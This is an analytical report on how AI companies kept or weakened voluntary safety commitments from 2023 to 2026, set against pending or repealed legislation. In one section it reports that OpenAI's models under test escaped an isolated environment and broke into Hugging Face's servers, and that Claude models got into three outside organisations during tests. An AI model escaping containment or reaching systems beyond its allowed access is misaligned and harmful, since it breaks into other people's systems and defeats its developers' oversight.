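The AI promises came with no stated consequences for breaking them, and no one was appointed to check whether companies kept them. The car-makers, by contrast, had to report their progress in grams each year. Academics, non-profit groups and reporters have tracked the AI companies' progress, relying mostly on what the companies choose to publish.

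### Scoring the White House commitments

For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and two colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using wording from the promises. They asked, for example, whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats and whether it rewarded outsiders who found flaws. They looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the promises' vague wording.

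The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The averages for each promise also varied widely:

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% | Companies that made neither got full marks |
| Publish what models can do and where they fail | 64% | All 16 described capabilities, but only 5 reported safety evaluations |
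| Research harms to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share private information with the government |
| Test models before release | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Help with large public problems | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
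| Let outsiders report flaws | 34% | Half of the companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The promise on model weights had the lowest average score. The paper gives two averages for it, because it scores Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another, but the promise ranks last with either one.

The 92% for labelling is misleading because half of the companies had nothing to label. The other half averaged 84%. Without the labelling promise, the overall average would be about 47%.

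The scores fit the paper industry's experience fairly well, because companies delivered most where doing so also served their business. Every company told the public what its models could do, which also served as advertising. Few published safety evaluations, which can contain bad news. Most of the companies whose models make images or sound help run an industry coalition that sets a labelling standard, but the EU's AI Act also requires labels, so a binding rule was on its way for this promise.

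Testing allows a better comparison of the theories. It takes time and may delay a launch, but American rules were also closest on this subject, since Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report their test results. The companies' average on testing was only 35%. However, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, documented tests by their own staff, while only Nvidia did so among the other ten. The six were also the companies most likely to train a model large enough for the order to cover. The prospect of regulation may explain the difference, but so may having a famous product and a reputation to lose.

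The result for model weights, surprising given their value, probably reflects the team's decision to score disclosure. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish any proof, and a detailed account of security measures could help thieves. A zero is therefore weak evidence of poor security. Silence about rewards for finding flaws is stronger evidence of a broken promise, since these rewards work only if outsiders hear about them. Salesforce claimed credit for such a programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

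Other choices made the scores too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also did the opposite. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The team also searched for conduct from the start of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. A practice older than the promise could therefore earn a point, and there is no record of what the companies would have done without the promise. The EPA's 33/50 programme gave similar credit for pollution cuts made before it began.

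The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Members of the forum averaged 74% and the others 41%. Every signatory faced the same Congress, so the threat of a federal law explains these gaps only if the larger developers had more to fear from it. Peer pressure is another possible explanation, since the forum publishes guidance on safety frameworks. But the July companies had negotiated a text that partly described what they were already doing, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies' businesses fitted the promises better from the start. Inflection signed in July but never joined the forum, and it scored 37%, though Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

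### Frontier safety frameworks by the Paris deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the frameworks were due on 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes Inflection co-founder Reid Hoffman, who looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in France. Inflection still had no published framework in late 2025.

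The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, graded the original sixteen signatories soon after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises the same tracker as showing that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Midas Project also thought the risk thresholds were vague at every company, including those that had published on time.

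The promise required little new from some companies. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI had adopted one by the end of that year. The deadline probably mattered more to the others. According to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies announced more than half of the twelve or so existing frameworks in 2025.

After the deadline, progress almost stopped. The non-profit METR, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models, tracks what all twenty signatories publish, including the four that joined later. The table combines METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) with its list of documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

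| What the signatory had published by late 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| A framework without at least one of these | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

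None of the six original signatories that missed the deadline had caught up. Only Nvidia published its first framework after February, and MLex (2025) reported that it had joined three days before the deadline.

Companies in the second row have not necessarily broken their commitments. The Seoul text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets them define thresholds by other means, such as estimates of risk. But Amazon and xAI had set no conditions for halting development, which the text also covers. A company might intend to stop without saying so in its framework, but then outsiders cannot tell when it should.

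Companies from the same country sometimes behaved differently, which is hard to explain by the threat of legislation at home. In South Korea, Naver published a framework in 2024, ahead of the deadline, while Samsung produced only a document about AI that runs on its devices. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 published a framework and the Technology Innovation Institute did not. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

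Mistral's case is particularly hard for the theory to explain. It was the only signatory based in the EU, where binding duties were certain and six months away when the promise fell due. It still had no published framework in July 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Halfteck's point about conditional threats offers one explanation, since publishing a voluntary framework would not have held back the EU's law.

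Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's reply that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. This is a fair point about safeguards that a company applies while running a model for its users, but it does not explain the missing framework, since Meta had published one while releasing downloadable models. A developer also has more reason to test a downloadable model before release, because it cannot recall the model afterwards.

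### Late and missing safety reports

The promises also led to arguments over individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Fortune (2025) called this an apparent violation of Google's promises. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming", the same answer the company had given a week earlier. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had published the equivalent document for Deep Research, its research agent, weeks after launch, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short.

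The White House commitments list what a company's report on a new model should include, such as the safety evaluations the company has run and significant limitations in the model's performance. They set no deadline for publishing it, so it is hard to call Google's delay a breach. But a late report is much less useful, because people are already using the model when they learn about its risks.

xAI's record is worse. It brought an eight-page draft framework to the Paris summit and set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version, which it missed, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July it released Grok 4 without any safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. The final framework carries the date 20 August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline.

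In February 2026, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework. The company had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and classified it as highly capable in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that under the framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI disputed the charge, but outsiders could at least debate it because the framework linked a rating to a required response.

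In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that the wording is often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

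### The 2026 scorecard

For the July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to early June. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The December figures come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 |
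| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | No | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | 0.33 |

Only Meta's grade improved. The falls in other companies' grades may partly reflect changes to the test, since the institute added a reviewer and two new measures, on safety incidents and military work. The evidence was also limited because four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, and the institute could not verify the others' answers. Axios noted that several reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk, which probably makes them strict graders.

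Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul, so they serve as a rough comparison group. Z.ai signed and scored about the same as Alibaba, while Mistral signed and scored below both non-signatories. Four of the five companies that published a framework scored higher than all four of these companies, but they are also large American developers with more staff and public attention. In this small sample, signing alone made no visible difference. Z.ai's chief executive was the only head of the nine companies to sign an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but Z.ai has yet to publish its framework.

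The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. This is not clearly a breach of the Seoul commitments, which allow a company's approach to "evolve" as long as it explains the change in public. The car-makers could not have revised their 140 g/km target this way.

### Who was watching

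The governments that collected the promises did little to follow them up in public. The UK government last updated its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, to add signatories. On the same day the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a tool for developers to report their safety work, but reporting is voluntary and the companies write their own answers. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted reports, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not.

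Companies could also pay outsiders to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to doing so, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The paper found that companies' compliance often remained unclear.

That left watchdogs, academics and reporters to raise the alarm, and they did, as Héritier and Lehmkuhl suggested outsiders might. But warnings need someone with the power to act on them. When the American nuclear industry's own inspectors reported a bad plant, a government regulator could shut it down. The Midas Project could give six companies an F, but the Seoul text included no penalty for the British or South Korean government to impose.

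## How AI companies acted as binding rules came nearer or receded, 2024 to 2026

The car-makers' record was informative because the threat of legislation changed while their promise stayed the same. Between 2024 and 2026, several binding rules on AI nearly passed, passed or disappeared, while most of the companies' promises stayed in place. If the threat matters, we would expect companies to have promised and delivered more as a rule came nearer and less as it receded.

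The test is rougher than the one for cars because no yearly figure tracks AI companies' conduct, and because companies can respond to a bill months before anyone votes on it.

### California's first attempt

The most serious American threat of legislation in 2024 was SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

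Democrats had large majorities in both chambers, and most of the leading American developers had headquarters or big offices in California. The bill therefore met Halfteck's two conditions, credibility and effectiveness, far better than anything in Congress. It was also potentially severe, because liability for a catastrophe has no obvious limit.

The companies disagreed about the bill. In July Anthropic offered to support it if legislators removed "broad pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to act against a company before its model had hurt anyone. A committee then removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new regulator, and narrowed that power. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was halfway between the original and Anthropic's suggestions, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". On the same day OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to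 oppose the bill, arguing that national security was a federal matter. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had also sent Wiener objections. A lobbyist told The Nation (2024) that Microsoft was officially neutral but preferred a national law.

Opponents used the voluntary commitments as a reason not to legislate. In its letter, OpenAI listed the White House commitments among the federal efforts already under way and wrote that they had "reinforced our existing practices", which suggests that they had changed little at OpenAI. In *Vote "No" on SB 1047* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that many of its members had signed the commitments because they favoured a national approach. In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and about a dozen other business groups repeated the argument when they asked Newsom for a veto. Klobuchar had complained of the same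 tactic in Congress.

Supporters of legislation also used the companies' promises in their arguments. *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress* reports Wiener's reply that his bill asked large developers to do "what they've already committed to doing". Anthropic based its case for the law on the weakness of voluntary plans. It argued that some companies had not written one, others had been vague, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. Anthropic also doubted that Congress would act in time.

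Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his veto message did not mention the commitments (Newsom, 2024). They were part of the lobbying, but there is no direct evidence that they decided the outcome. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom added that California "will not abandon its responsibility", so the threat of legislation weakened but did not disappear.

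On 29 August, the day after the state Assembly passed the bill, the US AI Safety Institute announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release. The agreements look like an attempt to forestall the bill, especially by OpenAI, which was arguing that federal bodies should do such work. But Anthropic had told Newsom a week earlier that the bill was probably worthwhile, and agreements of this kind take months to negotiate.

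The companies' frontier safety frameworks fit the theory less well. More than half of them appeared after the veto of SB 1047, which should have slowed the work if the bill had been the main reason to write one. The Seoul deadline explains the timing better than the bill does.

### The laws that passed

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom justified it partly by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out its duties, which include these:

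- Companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and review it every year.
- They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.
- Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report on its abilities, its limits and the results of safety assessments.
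- Any developer of such a model, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis. The Seoul promise to publish a framework thus became a legal duty, as did following the framework, though companies still largely choose what it contains.

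Lobbying had weakened the bill before it passed, as it does in Glachant's model. According to an earlier California Legislature analysis, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation, required some categories of incident to be reported only if they cause actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Wiener also dropped independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The EU's AI Act allows a fine of up to $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

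In August 2025 OpenAI also urged Newsom, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), to treat a developer as complying with state rules once it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A signature would have been enough, whatever the company did afterwards. The proposal resembles the car-makers' assumption that their commitment was a complete substitute for regulation. SB 53 contains no such general exemption.

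New York followed with the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The changes also brought the act close to California's law, so a company that already complies there will have little more to do. The act requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and takes effect in 2027.

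### A voluntary code with fines behind it

The EU's Code of Practice is the clearest case of a voluntary commitment made under a law that had already passed. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

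The Commission thus offered a benefit only to companies that signed, which no government had done for the promises of 2023 and 2024. Members of the 33/50 pollution programme similarly received fewer inspections.

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission also lists Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed, which found no Chinese companies on the list. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

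Mistral's signature is good evidence for the theory. A year later, it had still not published the frontier safety framework it had promised at Seoul. Both promises concerned the same models, but only the code had a regulator to enforce it. However, this is evidence about signing, and it reveals little about what Mistral delivered. The code's safety chapter is also optional for developers whose models pose no systemic risk, so many of the 26 signatories may have taken on little by signing.

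xAI's conduct fits too. Its overdue Seoul framework appeared 18 days after the EU's duties began, though criticism of the missing safety report for Grok 4 could also explain the timing.

Meta did the opposite of Mistral. It published a framework under the Seoul commitments when no law required one, then rejected the code as a law was about to apply. Meta still had to comply with the AI Act, so by refusing it gave up only the easier treatment given to signatories. It may also have expected support at home, since the Trump administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

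### The order that disappeared

President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The order had required developers to report on their largest models to the government, and no other federal rule had applied specifically to developers of advanced models. Opponents of SB 1047 had relied on the order four months earlier, when the California Chamber of Commerce assured Newsom that the federal government was "taking action". The Nation pointed out at the time that Republicans had promised to reverse the order.

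The repeal had no visible effect on the next commitment that came due. The deadline for the Seoul frameworks was three weeks later, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs around that time. They had presumably done most of the work before the repeal.

Over the following months, OpenAI, Google and Meta drew criticism for late or thin safety reports, as the theory predicts when a threat recedes. However, the order had required companies to report to the government, so its repeal did not change any duty to inform the public. Competition had also intensified. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price, and developers hurried to respond. Either the weaker threat or the stronger competition could have delayed the reports, and nobody has found a way to separate their effects.

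### Trying to override the states

With Biden's order gone, state laws were the main American threat, and the industry's allies in Washington tried to remove that threat through federal pre-emption. If Congress barred states from regulating AI developers, companies would escape laws such as SB 53, and any further American legislation would have to come from Congress.

In mid-2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to use a clause in the budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Ninety-nine senators voted to remove it (Alan Butler, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, 2025). Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that opposes pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. That autumn Trump asked Congress to put a similar clause in the annual defence bill. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle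 AI* (2025) named five Republicans in Congress who opposed pre-emption and predicted that a separate bill would not get the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. The Justice Department created the task force in January, but other steps had stalled by the spring, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In March 2026 Republicans in Congress tried a third time to pass pre-emption, hoping to attach it to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

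The most detailed proposal came in June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

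On 2 June, two days before that draft appeared, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law that would turn recent and pending state laws into national rules. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this "reverse federalism". In the formal models, firms make voluntary promises to avoid a law, but here the prospect of many different state laws seems to have made a single federal law more attractive to a company that could afford to comply with it.

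Pre-emption put more pressure on the states than on the companies. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. Before any court ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mostly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, since Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it.

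By early December 2026 no federal statute overrode state AI laws. The FTC had proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws, but EPIC disputed the FTC's power to do this. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan rewrote it so that stricter state laws would survive, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. An industry representative said his members wanted "a harmonized national approach" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

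### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pausing if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. In the third version, published in February 2026, Anthropic no longer makes this promise unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company would still delay development if it were the leading developer and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

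Anthropic gave three main reasons. Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. A single company could not meet some of the security requirements for the most capable models without government help. Federal policy had moved towards competitiveness, with little progress on safety. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors carried on.

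In the AI record, the third reason is the closest a company has come to stating that it weakened a promise because binding rules had not arrived. Glachant's firm breaks its promise because it no longer fears the punishment, whereas Anthropic argued that if it paused without a law on its rivals, it would lose its position and make nobody safer. This is the free-riding problem that Schumer described in 2023. It is also the most flattering explanation available to the company. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, and a pause would have been far more expensive in 2026 than when it made the promise in 2023.

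The timing fits the theory poorly, because California's SB 53 had taken effect eight weeks earlier. A law that fines companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to remove any promise they might break. This was probably not Anthropic's motive, since in December it had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. But that arrangement exposes a weakness in the law, because a company can put modest commitments in the document that the state enforces and ambitious ones in a document that it can change at will.

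### The threat returns in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported the same month that its Claude models had got into three outside organisations during tests. Several authorities then pressured the companies.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November. The suit relies on state laws against public nuisances and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a court to make the company change its practices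 and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that every major developer faces the same problem. If Bonta succeeds, breaking a voluntary safety promise could cost far more than SB 53's maximum fine.

The FTC was also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

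In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It had little chance of passing, but the elections of 3 November improved the prospects of milder bills. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan's rewritten bill would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement.

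For most of the autumn, Trump's statements made binding rules look less likely. In mid-September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A reasonable guess in December 2026 might be a one-in-three chance of a binding federal law on frontier developers by the end of 2028, up from the under 5% that a company could have estimated in May 2024.

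### What companies did in the autumn of 2026

Soon after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI strengthened its containment and slowed some training, steps it had taken by 18 August according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. On 22 August it asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training and testing for similar break-ins. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a "surprising 180" because OpenAI had opposed the law in 2024, but the 2024 bill was SB 1047. Diario TI describes the request as a change of emphasis, since OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom had not named SB 53.

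Both steps came before Bonta's subpoena, the FTC's public confirmation of its inquiry and the elections, so the incident explains them better than the threat of new law does. A firm that asks for a stricter law also fits the formal models badly. OpenAI may have reasoned that it would have to do the monitoring anyway, and that a law would impose the same expense on its rivals.

On 28 September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not met the company's safety standards. The next day Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor and a board committee to receive the reports (NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026)). The accord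 contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

Trump was hardly threatening the companies when he collected these promises. He said that day that he would "never stifle" the technology's growth, and the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that the companies' leaders had drafted the principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), whereas in 1998 the Commission had largely dictated terms to the car-makers.

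Yet the external auditor was a notable addition. Wiener had dropped audits from SB 53 a year earlier. By September 2026 Obernolte and Trahan had proposed them for large developers, and Newsom was signing laws that set standards for independent AI auditors and created a register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The day after the accord, Newsom left open calling legislators back for a special session on AI (CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*). The companies had volunteered much the same measure legislators were about to ask for. The accord also said "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which suggests an attempt to shape a law more than to prevent one.

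Two companies soon gave access to outside evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR and Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says the groups can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

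Any new law would also apply to Google and Meta, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have had reasons of their own to act. Both had disclosed serious incidents that summer and received FTC subpoenas. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) noted that its prospectus warned of existential risks to humanity. OpenAI was discussing a share sale of its own. Outside evaluators could reassure investors who had read such a warning, and might help a company defend itself in court. Competition may also have played a part, since OpenAI made its announcement a month after Anthropic.

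Incidents seem the most likely reason the companies acted that autumn. They came first, affected the companies that did the most, and prompted much of the pressure from governments. The threat of legislation probably influenced what the companies offered, because the pending bills had outside scrutiny in common. Investors may have mattered as much as legislators at Anthropic, but outsiders cannot tell, because the companies have not published their internal discussions.

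### The events side by side

A handful of events with many possible causes can show only an association between the threat of legislation and what companies did. The association is also uneven. It is strongest for signing, as with the EU's code, and for the companies' choice of outside audits in 2026. Five cases fit the theory badly:

- Companies published most of their Seoul frameworks after the veto of SB 1047 and around the time of the federal repeal.
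- Meta rejected the EU's code just as the law behind it was about to apply.
- OpenAI asked California for a stricter law.
- Anthropic dropped its promise to pause soon after California's law took effect.
- Six companies signed the September accord with a president who had ruled out restrictions.

The theory can account for some of these cases. Anthropic, for instance, was probably responding more to Washington than to California. But if the theory can explain every case by choosing a different government as the source of the threat, it predicts very little.

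| Date | Event | Threat | What companies did | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | SB 1047 passes California's legislature | Nearer | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to federal testing | Talks already under way |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Recedes | Kept writing safety frameworks | Seoul deadline |
| January 2025 | Trump cancels Biden's order | Recedes | Published frameworks, then some late or thin safety reports | Seoul deadline, then competition |
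| July and August 2025 | EU code appears and the AI Act's duties begin | Nearer | Most large Western developers signed, xAI signed in part, Meta refused | Easier treatment for signatories |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Nearer | OpenAI had asked for signatures to count as compliance | Wish for uniform rules |
| December 2025 | Trump orders lawsuits against state AI laws | Recedes | OpenAI later proposed a federal law based on state ones | Cost of differing state laws |
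| February 2026 | No new rule, but little prospect of a federal law | Low federally, higher in California | Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause | Competition and unclear tests |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins | Nearer | OpenAI slowed some training and asked for a stricter SB 53 | The incidents themselves |
| September 2026 | California subpoenas OpenAI, and bills multiply | Nearer | Six companies signed the White House accord | Election politics and public pressure |
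| October and November 2026 | FTC demands, Democratic election wins, California's lawsuit | Nearer | Anthropic and OpenAI admitted outside evaluators | Incidents, investors and rivalry |
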